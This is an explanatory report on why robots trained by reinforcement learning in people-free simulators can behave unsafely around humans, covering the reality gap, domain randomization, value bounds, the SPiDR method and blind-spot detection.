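# Robots trained in simulation without people: how and why they fail around humans

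## How robots are trained in simulation, and why people are left out

Reinforcement learning (RL) produces a robot's control program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and changes to collect more reward. Most of these trials take place in a physics simulator, software that computes how bodies move, collide and fall. A typical simulation contains the robot, the ground and perhaps some objects. Engineers seldom add people, and the simulated people they do add are crude.

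The finished program then runs on a robot that people can walk up to. Such robots are already used outside the laboratory. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) names three makers of four-legged robots, ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics, that have reported building reinforcement learning into their control systems. The uses include industrial inspection, rescue and last-mile delivery (the final leg of a parcel's journey).

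### States, actions and rewards

RL needs a mathematical description of the task, and the standard one is the Markov decision process. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, break it into five parts. The *states* are all the situations that can arise, and the *actions* are everything the robot can do. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

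In a hypothetical example, engineers train a delivery robot in a simulated corridor that is straight, empty and 20 metres long, with a door at the far end. The state is the robot's position, heading and speed. Ten times a second, the robot takes an action, which sets the speed of each wheel. The simulator's physics provides the transition function. The robot earns 100 points for reaching the door and loses 10 for touching a wall, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

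A *policy* is the function that turns what the robot senses into what it does next; engineers also call it the controller. Nowadays it is usually a neural network, a large formula whose output depends on many adjustable numbers. Training searches for the numbers that make the expected sum of discounted rewards as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and E is an average over everything that varies by chance. A policy that drives the delivery robot at one metre per second needs 200 steps to reach the door, so the 100 points count for 100 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13. At two metres per second it needs 100 steps, and the same points count for about 37. Training therefore favours the faster policy, although nobody wrote a rule about speed. The faster policy is better in an empty corridor, but the sum has no term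 for someone stepping out of an office, because that never happens in the simulator.

A real robot can't observe the state directly and has to rely on its sensors. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a fuller version of the model, the partially observable Markov decision process. In this version, a sensor model turns each state into an observation, and the policy acts on a belief about the state built from past observations and actions. The delivery robot's observation might be the distances a laser scanner measures to the surfaces around it. A person behind a half-open door in the real building is part of the state but missing from the observation.

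### From the simulator to the robot

*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour et al., 2025), which presents a free toolkit for robot learning, describes the usual process in four steps: building a simulated environment that matches the real one, writing a reward function for the desired behaviour, training a policy in the simulator, and deploying it on the robot. Engineers repeat the second and third steps many times. Reinforcement learning (RL) is good at finding policies that collect reward, but these policies often behave in odd ways that nobody foresaw, so the engineers have to rewrite the reward function.

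Training begins with a network that issues more or less random commands. The simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot in parallel, and after each batch of attempts the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that commands followed by more reward become more likely. Engineers also use domain randomization, in which they vary the simulator's settings between copies (floor friction, the robot's load, sensor noise) so that the network learns to work across a range of conditions.

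Zero-shot transfer means running a policy trained in simulation on a real robot with no further training. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2020) call it the most straightforward transfer method. They say it is possible when the simulator is realistic enough or the simulated experience is broad enough. Tang and colleagues found that many of the more mature results in their survey used it, especially in walking and navigation, where the physics is fairly stable and easy to simulate.

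The alternative is fine-tuning, in which RL continues on the physical robot, and it is becoming more practical. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) reports more than 100 real-world training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a race car. *SLowRL* (2026) describes a method that cut fine-tuning time on jumping and trotting tasks by 46.5% compared with a standard algorithm, while using a separate recovery policy to enforce safety limits. The method is motivated by the risk of mechanical failure, though, and fine-tuning does not by itself bring people into training. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) points out that practitioners often isolate a robot while it learns so that it cannot break anything important, and that such a place "would likely not contain any people".

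There is still a strong case for doing most of the learning in simulation, because it is much faster than training on a real robot. Zakka and colleagues measured about 106,000 simulated steps per second for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, on one data-centre graphics card. Their policies issue 50 commands a second on real hardware, so the simulator runs about 2,100 times faster than the robot. They train walking policies for 300 million steps, which would take a single real robot 69 days without a pause. Others have cut the time further. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid locomotion policies in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*), and *FlashNav* (2026) reports mean training times of 30 to 50 seconds for policies that steer robots around cluttered rooms.

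Training in simulation also avoids the damage that trial and error can do in the real world. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) warns that failed attempts on real machines would destroy too many robots and, with some kinds, such as flying robots, would endanger people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early catalogue of how learning systems can cause accidents, uses the term "safe exploration" for the problem of keeping a learner's experiments from doing irrecoverable harm. It also lists "robustness to distributional shift", which concerns systems that meet inputs very different from those they trained on. Simulation avoids the first problem but introduces the second, because the delivery robot learns to drive without hurting anyone and then has to work in a building unlike anything it learned in.

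### Why the simulator has no people in it

Engineers can score most tasks without including people in the simulation. Zakka and colleagues list every input to their walking policies and every term that adds to or subtracts from the reward. The inputs are the direction of gravity, the body's velocity and rotation, the positions and speeds of the joints, the previous action, the operator's command and, for humanoids, a clock that paces the steps. The sixteen reward terms include how closely the robot follows the commanded speed, how it lifts and places its feet, how upright it stays and how much energy it uses. Apart from the ground and the operator's command, none of the inputs or reward terms involves anything outside the robot. For policies that follow a joystick, the simulator restricts collisions to the feet, so an arm that swung into an obstacle would pass through it.

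Seo and colleagues deliberately keep training simple, adding a reward term only where they find it necessary. In their walking simulation, the only outside contact besides the ground is random pushes, which come every five to ten seconds in the ordinary setting. The policy is rewarded for keeping to the commanded speed and staying upright despite the pushes, so it treats a person leaning on the robot as another push. According to *GentleHumanoid* (2025), most humanoid policies treat outside forces as disturbances to suppress.

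A reasonable defence of leaving people out of simulation is that walking and deciding where to walk are separate jobs. A walking policy follows commands, and the human operator or navigation program that issues them is responsible for not hitting anyone. Under that division, the policy needs no more information about people than a car's gearbox does. I think this defence holds until a robot and a person come into contact.

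At that moment the walking policy itself determines how hard the robot pushes back. And the defence does not cover a navigation policy that also learned in empty rooms. Da and colleagues trace the wider problem to researchers designing rewards for the simulator at hand rather than the real world, so the rewards don't cover cases that the simulator lacks.

People are also hard to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues describe human behaviour as complex, dependent on context and often irrational, and say that simulators typically reduce people to simplified agents with preset movements and basic reactions. Tang and colleagues add that human behaviour is often non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on past events as well as the present state. This violates the assumption on which the whole formalism rests. Someone whose foot the delivery robot clipped this morning may freeze when it approaches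 this afternoon, even if its position and speed are the same as before. Engineers can model friction with a formula and measure the number it needs, but they have no comparable formula for people. *SymBridge* (2025) notes that many widely used simulators do not support human-robot interaction, and the common benchmarks for robot arms that Thumm, Trost and Althoff reviewed in *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) had no humans in them.

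The remaining option is to train robots with real people, but Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, describe real-world interaction with people as expensive, safety-critical and often ethically constrained. Recordings of people also provide far less data than training uses. Jiang and colleagues built the simulated people for their object-handover experiments from recordings of 13 pairs of participants, whereas training a walking policy takes hundreds of millions of simulation steps. Those recordings show people handing objects to each other, and recording people with a robot requires a robot that already works.

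Tang and colleagues' survey shows the consequences. By 2024, walking policies had reached commercial products, while systems that learned to interact with people had only been tried in confined real-world settings. Still, policies trained quickly in simulation can work near people. In the *FlashNav* experiments, pedestrians stepped without warning into the paths of four robots, and the robots avoided them and reached their goals. A policy that avoids obstacles will also avoid many pedestrians, but four staged scenes cannot show how often it will fail to avoid one.

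### Four ways the omission can matter

The delivery robot could plausibly end up in a real building where people walk. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) presents a robot for last-mile delivery and points out that delivery routes can run indoors.

- The robot may not sense the person, because its scanner, or the network's internal summary of the scan, gives the same result as for an empty corridor.
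- It may sense the person and brush past at full speed, because nothing in training took points away for striking or frightening anyone.
- If the engineers did add simulated people, these may have behaved unlike real ones, for instance by always stepping aside, so that the robot drives towards a gap that never opens.
- A person may put the robot into a physical state it never trained in, by leaning on it, lifting one side or holding it back by its parcel.

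These failures need different repairs. If a policy loses no reward by driving fast past people, a better scanner will not slow it down. Adding a penalty for collisions will not help a robot that cannot detect what it is about to hit, and training with more lifelike pedestrians will not help one that someone has tipped onto two wheels.

One accident can involve several of these at once. *SoftMimic* (Margolis, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes humanoids that are trained with a reward for copying recorded human movements exactly. When such a robot unexpectedly touches a person, its controller treats any deviation from the recorded movement as an error and corrects it with large, uncontrolled forces. The contact is unfamiliar, and the reward does not discourage the force.

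### Which failures count

This report is about unsafe behaviour near people that results from something missing in training. Such behaviour fits the definition of an accident that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) quotes from the 2016 catalogue, in which the designer had a certain task in mind and the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". That definition alone is too wide. A brake that snaps, an intruder who takes over the controls or an operator who steers the robot into a crowd can injure someone just as badly, but adding people to the simulator would not prevent those injuries.

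A workable test is to ask whether the robot would still have done what it did if the hardware had been sound, nobody had interfered and the operator had followed the instructions. Some cases involve both operator error and a gap in training. For example, an operator who sends a robot trained only for empty corridors into a crowded lobby has made a mistake, but the mistake leads to an injury because of the gap in training. Applying the test also requires knowing how the engineers trained the controller, which public accounts of incidents rarely describe.

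## The reality gap: wrong values and missing things

Suppose the simulator gives the delivery robot's corridor a friction coefficient of 0.8, while the real floor, freshly mopped, has 0.4. Braking from two metres per second, the simulated robot can stop in about 25 centimetres, but the real one needs about 51. Suppose also that someone is kneeling in the real corridor to pick up papers. The engineers can correct the friction by changing one number, but they can't add the person that way because nothing in the simulator represents a person.

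Both are examples of the *reality gap*, or sim-to-real gap, which is any difference between the simulator and the world that changes how a policy performs. The wrong friction is a *parameter mismatch*, because the simulator includes friction but gives it the wrong value. The person is a *missing element*, something in the world with no counterpart in the simulator. A difference is a missing element if no setting of the simulator's existing parameters would reproduce what happens in the real corridor.

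Aljalbout and colleagues list wrong parameters separately from things that simulators leave out, such as batteries. A motor's strength depends on the voltage it receives, so a robot with a drained battery may be unable to accelerate as its policy requires, yet few simulators model batteries. An engineer who adds a battery model also adds parameters, which may have wrong values. Adding people to a simulator likewise introduces parameters that may be wrong, and simulated pedestrians have other problems as well.

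The survey also separates the reality gap from the *performance gap*, the difference between a policy's expected total reward in the simulator and in the world:

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Engineers mostly try to shrink the performance gap, because a policy can work well in the world even if its simulator was inaccurate. But the performance gap measures only the difference in reward. If the delivery robot brushes past the kneeling person and reaches the door on time, it gets the same 100 points as in the empty corridor, so the gap is zero.

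### Where simulator and world differ

Da and colleagues sort the causes of the gap, and the remedies, by the part of the decision process they affect. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to a person missing from the simulator.

| Part | How simulator and world differ | Remedies in the survey | What is lost without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Real sensors are noisier and miss things | Random lighting, textures and camera positions; aligning simulated with real images; combining sensors | The shape of a body in the scan or image |
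| Action | Simulated commands are simpler and take effect at once | Training with delays; filters that block unsafe commands; training against disturbed actions | Nothing directly |
| Transition | The same action leads to a different next state | Random friction and motor strength; correcting the simulator with real data | Someone who moves, blocks the way or pushes |
| Reward | The reward covers only what can happen in the simulator | Reshaped rewards; rewards drafted by language models | Any loss of points for contact |

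A wrong friction value affects one row of the table, but a missing person affects three, and fixing only one of those rows may change nothing. If the engineers subtract 1,000 points for hitting a person but leave the corridor empty, the robot never loses those points in training and learns the same policy.

### The standard remedies, step by step

*System identification* means measuring the real robot to find the right numbers for the simulator. The engineers drive the robot and record its commands and movements. They replay the same commands in the simulator, compare the two paths, and adjust friction, mass or motor delay until the paths agree. Aljalbout and colleagues give a standard score for the comparison, the average squared distance between simulated and real states over a recording of T steps:

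E = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim − s_real‖²

Different simulator values can fit the same recording. In the survey's example, a block that is hard to push may be heavy, rough, or both. The problem is worse when the simulator leaves something out, because fitting can only change values the simulator already has. If someone had been holding on to the delivery robot's parcel during the recording, the best fit in a simulator without people would be a heavier robot or a stickier floor.

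When the simulator's basic assumptions are wrong, engineers can train a second network on the differences between simulated and real motion and add its output to the simulator's. These *residual models* supply missing physics, such as the extra aerodynamic forces on fast drones. They reproduce only effects that occur in the recordings of real motion, so modeling what people do to a robot would require recordings that include people.

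*Domain randomization* avoids looking for the one right value. The engineers choose a distribution μ for the simulator's settings ξ, with friction ranging from 0.3 to 1.0, say, and the load from 0 to 20 kilograms. Training then maximises the average result:

maximise E_ξ∼μ [J_ξ(π)]

A delivery robot trained this way cannot count on a dry floor, so it learns to brake early enough for most floors in the range. Aljalbout and colleagues credit the method with contributing to some of the field's best-known results, including robot hands that manipulate objects and drones that race at champion level. But Da and colleagues report that heavy randomization can make training unstable. One solution is to start with narrow ranges and widen them as the policy succeeds.

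*Simulated delay* reproduces the time a real robot needs to sense, compute and act. If a laser scan is 100 milliseconds old when the policy receives it, a robot moving at two metres per second has travelled 20 centimetres since the scan. The simulator puts each observation in a queue and gives the policy an old one, with a delay that can vary between copies of the simulation. The robot's commands can go through a similar queue. Delay breaks the Markov assumption, because what happens next depends on commands that are still in the queue. Da and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. The policy can receive its recent commands as extra input, which can make the learning problem exponentially larger, or a separate model can predict the present state from those commands.

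A policy trained in an empty corridor with a 100-millisecond delay learns to stay far enough from walls to allow for the robot's own movement during the delay. A person walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second comes another 14 centimetres closer in that time, and training did not require the policy to leave that extra margin.

*Fine-tuning* exposes the real robot to policies that may still be unsafe. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) builds a large collection of policies in simulation and scores each by its worst safety result across many physical settings. The real robot then tries policies from the collection one at a time. After every trial, a statistical model updates its predictions of reward and safety, and the robot skips any policy whose predicted safety, minus a margin for uncertainty, falls below a limit. The robot finds good policies within minutes, but the method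 assumes that the real physical settings lie within the simulated set.

*SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) relies on simulation much less, because simulators handle sponges, marker traces and poured water badly. The robot learns a set of safe movements in a crude simulator, then learns the task itself in the real world. A two-armed mobile robot learned tasks involving a lot of physical contact in under an hour. So fine-tuning can cope with something nobody has modelled, provided the robot encounters it while learning. That is easy to arrange with a sponge, but a person would have to encounter the robot repeatedly while its policy is still wrong. SLAC's safe movements also come from a simulator that contains only the obstacles its designers put there.

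### How much reward a wrong simulator can cost

A standard result in RL theory limits how much a policy's value can differ between two worlds. The *value* V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards. If each reward lies between 0 and R_max, the value lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ).

The result measures the simulator's error by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities two predictions give to the same event. If the simulator gives the wheels a 2% chance of slipping at the next step, the real chance is 3%, and the predictions otherwise agree, the distance is 0.01. Let ε be the largest distance over all states and actions, and let the policy and the rewards be the same in the simulator and in reality.

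The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Subtracting the simulator's version of this equation from the real one cancels the immediate rewards. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) then splits the remainder in two:

V_real(s) − V_sim(s) = γ Σ P_real(s′) [V_real(s′) − V_sim(s′)] + γ Σ [P_real(s′) − P_sim(s′)] V_sim(s′)

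Here s′ runs over the possible next states, and P_real and P_sim are their probabilities. (If the policy chooses its actions at random, both sums are averages over those actions.)

Let Δ be the largest difference in value at any state. The first sum, with its factor γ, is at most γΔ. The second reflects the wrong probabilities. Moving a fraction ε of the probability can change the average of a quantity between 0 and M by at most εM, and here M is R_max/(1 − γ). Therefore:

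Δ ≤ γΔ + γεR_max/(1 − γ)

Moving γΔ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the bound:

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γεR_max/(1 − γ)²

This is the simulation lemma, which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002). With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99, and the highest possible value is 100. A simulator that is off by one percentage point at each step therefore comes with almost no guarantee.

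Part of that bad news comes from the method of proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the standard argument adds a fresh error of ε at every step, until it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. For rewards between 0 and 1, and with ε again as total variation, their corrected bound is:

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

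The same numbers now give about 49.7, so the policy could still lose half its value. Lobel and Parr show that no better formula is possible by constructing two worlds that differ by exactly this amount. The robot earns a reward of 1 at every step forever in one world, while in the other it has a probability ε at each step of entering a state that gives no reward and that it can never leave. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes this as a reason to train better simulators instead of refining the analysis.

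The worst case is when the simulator lacks an irreversible event that, like a serious accident, has a small chance of happening at each step. If the robot takes ten steps per second and the chance is 1% per step, the event has a 63% chance of happening within ten seconds.

Someone has to extend the simulator's list of states before the bound can be applied to a missing person. The proof assumes that the simulator and the real world share one list, and a simulated empty corridor has no state for "person kneeling five metres ahead". Once the list includes such states, ε can approach 1. For a robot moving at two metres per second, the simulator predicts a position 20 centimetres further on after a tenth of a second. If a person is in the way, the real robot ends up pressed against them. The simulated and real distributions of outcomes don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1. The standard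 bound then becomes 9,900, which is meaningless when the maximum is 100. Lobel and Parr's bound becomes 99, which guarantees only the reward of the current step.

People are in the robot's way only some of the time, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* derives a version of the bound that averages the error over the states the robot actually visits. If a person blocks the robot on one step in a thousand and the simulator is otherwise perfect, the average ε is 0.001 and the bound falls to 9.9. This is reassuring about reward, but the reward does not measure what happens to the person, and at ten steps per second a person blocks the robot's path every 100 seconds.

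*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) applies the same mathematics to harm by replacing the reward with a separate safety cost. It finds that the gap raises the data needed only when the simulator is optimistic, meaning that it predicts less cost than occurs in the real world. A simulator without people is always optimistic about injuries to people.

The bound shows that accuracy on average does not guarantee safety. It describes the worst case, though, so it does not show that a particular policy will fail, and many policies transfer well from simulators that are off by far more than one percentage point.

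### Why random friction never produces a person

Domain randomization can only produce worlds that the simulator's settings can describe. In a simulator without people, the probability that the scanner detects a pair of legs three metres ahead is zero on a dry or wet floor, with a heavy load or a weak motor. Widening the ranges of these settings or running more copies of the simulation won't change that.

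To add a person to the simulation, engineers would need to give them a position and speed in the state, a shape for the sensors to detect, a rule for moving, and a place in the reward. Once the simulator contains people, engineers can randomize their number, speed and habits like other parameters. Aljalbout and colleagues' recipe for successful transfer follows the same order, starting with a simulation that represents every variable relevant to the application and turning later to methods for coping with the remaining gap.

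Defenders of broad variation reasonably argue that training may not need to include people. A robot that has practised on slippery floors, with heavy loads and under random shoves may have learned habits, such as keeping a safety margin or regaining its balance, that also help in situations nobody simulated. Some methods encourage this directly. In adversarial training, a second learner applies disturbances chosen to make the robot fail. In rapid motor adaptation, a network infers the current conditions and the policy adjusts to them.

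The reply is strongest for physical contact, since a policy that recovers from simulated shoves should often recover from someone leaning on it too. It is much weaker for the moments before contact. The person kneeling in the corridor doesn't affect the robot's motion until the robot touches them, so a policy that reacts to unexpected motion reacts too late. A policy with a scanner may avoid the person as it would a box, if it can tell the person from empty space. Otherwise the robot would have to move slowly everywhere, which ordinary training discourages because faster policies collect more reward.

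### Making caution part of the training

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization", makes safety a constraint separate from the reward. The policy maximises its reward J while keeping its expected discounted safety cost C within a budget d.

A small example in the paper shows why training with randomization alone can produce a robot that exceeds its cost budget. The robot chooses between actions A and B, and each may lead to a state that gives a reward but also adds to the cost. With one choice of numbers, the probability of reaching that state is 55% for A and 50% for B in every simulator, and the budget allows 55%. In the real world, the probabilities are 60% and 55%. Training selects A because it earns more reward and just meets the budget in simulation, but A exceeds the budget in reality. Adding simulators does not help if they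 are all wrong in the same direction.

As and colleagues prove a bound on the real cost that resembles the one on value:

C_real(π) ≤ average C_sim(π) + [γL/(1 − γ)] × average D

D is the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real predictions of the next state, which also takes into account how far apart the predicted states are. L limits how sharply the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states. If the right-hand side stays within the budget, the real cost does too.

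Nobody can compute D without data from the real robot, so SPiDR substitutes the disagreement among its simulators. At each training step it takes the current state and action and runs them through n simulators with different random settings. It then computes the variance of each component of the predicted next state and adds these up to get v(s, a). Training uses the increased cost:

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λv(s, a)

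The number λ sets the degree of pessimism. If the delivery robot takes a corner at high speed, its simulated copies end up in different places depending on the friction, so v is large and counts against the policy as if the robot had done some harm. At low speed, the copies end up close together and the penalty is almost zero. The rest of the training procedure stays the same. Eight simulators were enough to keep harm within the set limit in the tasks that tested different values of n.

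The main theorem guarantees that a policy that meets the budget with the increased cost also meets it in the real world, provided the penalty is at least as large as the true error term. It assumes that a policy within the budget exists, expected cost changes smoothly between neighbouring states, and the distance D is finite. A second theorem allows disagreement to replace D if the real dynamics are close to the average of the randomized simulators at every state and action, the state space is bounded, and the simulators' predictions differ by some minimum amount. Even then, the limit on D includes a term for the remaining mismatch, which adding simulators cannot remove.

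### What SPiDR achieved on real robots

As and colleagues tested the method on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three fixed obstacles, and each collision incurred a penalty equal to the car's kinetic energy at that moment. The Go1 followed speed commands and incurred a penalty of 1 at every step in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range. Each policy was trained entirely in simulation, then ran five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

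SPiDR stayed within the budget on both robots, while plain domain randomization met the budget in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality. SPiDR's caution did not reduce the car's reward, because driving more slowly kept the car from overshooting the goal, as it often did with plain randomization. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. RAMU, an earlier method for robust and safe RL, followed the commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. However, RAMU trained without domain randomization, so the comparison is less informative.

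The researchers also tried two simpler precautions. Tightening the car's budget during training, even to zero, did not keep it within the real limit. In a simulated version of the car task, plain randomization remained unsafe even when they widened the random range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. This counts against the idea that a robot will learn caution from enough variation alone.

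The method is not strictly "zero-shot", because the researchers choose λ through repeated trials on the real robot. They start with a large value and lower it until the cost comes close to the budget. The first run is safe if the starting value is large enough, and judging that requires some idea of how accurate the simulator is.

### Whether the guarantee extends to people

One experiment, the simulated car task, does involve a missing element. The training simulator left out the forces between tyres and ground, and the test simulator included them. Of the four methods compared, only SPiDR stayed within the budget. This is the best evidence here that general caution can compensate for something missing from training.

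The result probably depends on where tyre forces matter. They are largest when a car moves fast and turns hard, which is also where simulators with different settings make different predictions. The penalty slowed the car in the right places, even though none of the simulators contained the physics that made those places dangerous. But people can also appear where friction matters little. On a straight, flat stretch of corridor, all the copies of the delivery robot predict the same outcome, so the penalty is small and the robot drives fast, even though someone may step out of an office.

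The assumptions also rule out this case. As and colleagues measure the closeness of real and simulated dynamics by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real world can produce an outcome to which the simulators give zero probability, such as a person blocking a corridor that is always empty in simulation. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) describes a similar condition in earlier work, where transfer was safe as long as the new environment preserved the safety-related dynamics.

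None of the SPiDR experiments included people, and the Go1's cost function covered only its own joints. The method could be extended to people if some of its simulators contained them. Simulators with and without a pedestrian behind the office door would predict different outcomes as the robot passes, and the penalty would then slow the robot near doors. The engineers would first need a model of how the pedestrian moves.

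## People the robot cannot tell apart from empty space

Engineers can train the delivery robot to slow down at the office door by putting a pedestrian behind it in the simulator, provided the robot's sensors can detect the pedestrian. Suppose its laser scanner sweeps a single horizontal plane 40 centimetres above the floor. Someone who has fainted in the corridor lies below that plane, so the scan looks the same as one of an empty corridor, and the robot keeps driving at two metres per second, as it learned to do in simulation.

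*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) calls such a state a *blind spot*. Its example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator that covers steering, turning and stopping but contains no emergency vehicles. When the car meets an ambulance on a real road, it confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. A longer version of the work, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), attributes the mistake to the car's representation of the road, in which an ambulance and a big white car are identical.

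### What makes a state a blind spot

The definition starts from two sets of states. S_real contains every situation that can arise in the world, and S_sim contains every state the robot can represent. Each real situation corresponds to one simulated state, which can be written φ(s_real) = s_sim. The map φ is many-to-one, so a single simulated state may stand for thousands of real situations. A function A(s, a) is 0 if action a is acceptable in situation s and 1 if it is not. With π_sim as the policy from the simulator, the state s_sim is a blind spot if:

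there is some s_real with φ(s_real) = s_sim and A(s_real, π_sim(s_sim)) = 1

For the delivery robot, one such state might be "ten metres from the door, heading straight, two metres per second, scan clear". The robot could be in this state whether the corridor is empty, has a sheet of paper on the floor, or has an unconscious person in it. Driving on is fine in the first two cases but not in the third, and that one case is enough to make the state a blind spot.

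Whether a state is a blind spot depends on the robot's action as well as its sensors. With the same scanner, a robot that crept along and stopped at the lightest touch might be acting acceptably in all three corridors, in which case the state would no longer be a blind spot. So engineers can remove a blind spot either by giving the robot information that distinguishes the situations or by making it choose an action that is acceptable in all of them.

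More training in a simulator without people will not teach a robot to avoid a person who looks like empty space in its scan. A policy is a function, so the same input always produces the same command, or the same probabilities of commands. In that simulator, driving on is the best command for a clear scan, however many trials the robot runs.

Adding people who lie below the scanner's plane does not supply the missing information either. It only changes the average result of that one command. Suppose driving on earns 1 point if the corridor is empty and loses 1,000 if someone is lying there, while stopping earns nothing. If a person is present in a fraction p of the cases, driving on pays when:

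(1 − p) − 1,000p > 0, or p < 1/1,001

No choice of penalty makes the robot stop only for people. Below that fraction, the trained robot runs into the person, and above it, the robot stays out of every corridor with a clear scan, including the empty ones.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore prefer to leave the policy unchanged and train a second program to predict its blind spots, so the robot can ask for help there. Their argument depends on the policy receiving identical input in both situations, and for some policies that input includes past readings. If the scanner detected the person standing a few seconds before they fell, a policy with memory could distinguish that corridor from an empty one.

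### What a safe pass proves

The method finds blind spots using an *oracle*, a person or a system with better sensors that can see the true situation. The oracle gives a limited number of labels, each marking the robot's action as acceptable or unacceptable. These labels are unreliable in two ways.

*State representation noise* arises because the oracle labels a real situation, but the robot records the label under its own coarser state, which can cover many different situations. Acceptable labels therefore can't prove that a state is safe, however many there are, although a single unacceptable label proves that it is a blind spot. If 1 in 50 of the real situations behind a state contains a person, the chance of 50 acceptable labels in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The robot needs 149 observations of that state to have a 95% chance of encountering a person at least once. Even that figure assumes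 independent observations, whereas people tend to come at particular times, so a week of night-time deliveries would provide many acceptable labels but almost no information about whether the state is safe at lunchtime.

*Action mismatch noise* arises when the oracle shows what it would do without judging the robot's choice. For example, the oracle may steer left of a pillar where the robot would have gone right. The robot records a warning because the actions differ, although both routes were safe.

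Ramakrishnan and colleagues compare five types of feedback. In four of them, the labelled states come from either random selection or an expert's demonstrations, and the expert either judges the robot's intended action or only shows their own. In the fifth, corrections, the robot acts and a supervisor interrupts it before it does something unacceptable.

### From labels to a warning

The next step uses the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a form of *expectation maximization*, to estimate how reliable the labels are. The algorithm first treats the share of warnings among each state's labels as a rough probability that the state is a blind spot. From these probabilities it estimates α, the overall proportion of blind spots, and how often blind spots and safe states each receive a warning. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability for every state, and repeats both steps until the estimates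 stop changing.

If the expert judges the robot's actions directly, a safe state can never receive a warning, so a single warning raises the probability to 1. For a state with n acceptable labels and no warnings, the calculation reduces to:

P(blind spot) = αqⁿ / (αqⁿ + 1 − α)

Here q is the chance that a blind spot yields an acceptable label. If a tenth of all states are blind spots and q is 0.98, as in the corridor, the probability that a state is a blind spot is 9.1% after five acceptable labels, 3.9% after 50 and 0.5% after 149.

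A robot can be in too many states for anyone to collect 149 labels for each, so the researchers use a classifier to extend the results to unlabelled states. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Because blind spots are rare, it could be right most of the time by labelling every state safe. *Oversampling* counters this by repeating the blind-spot examples until both classes are equally common.

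The repetition makes blind spots look more frequent than they are, so the researchers calibrate the classifier. They set aside 30% of the data and use it to choose the warning threshold at which the classifier flags about the same share of states as the algorithm estimated to be blind spots. The robot then asks the oracle for an action whenever the predicted probability exceeds that threshold.

### Results in two games

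Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games, each with a training version and a modified version that stood in for the real world. In *Catcher*, a program moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. In the modified version, some of the fruit on the right-hand side is bad, and the program loses 100 points if the paddle is directly under it, but the program receives only the positions of the paddle and the fruit. In *Flappy Bird*, a bird flies between pipes. The training version rewards flying high, but the modified version deducts 100 points for flying high near low copper pipes, and the program cannot distinguish copper from steel.

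A computer program acted as the expert, either a "strict" one that accepted only the best action or a "lenient" one that rejected only the more serious mistakes. The table gives results in Catcher for states not in the feedback. The F1 score combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1.

| Feedback | Source of the states | What produces a warning | F1, strict expert | F1, lenient expert |
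|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, judged | Random selection | Expert rejects the program's action | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random, compared | Random selection | Expert's action differs | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, judged | Expert's play | Expert rejects the action in a later review | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, compared | Expert's play | Expert's action differs | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | Program's play | Expert interrupts | 0.461 | 0.520 |

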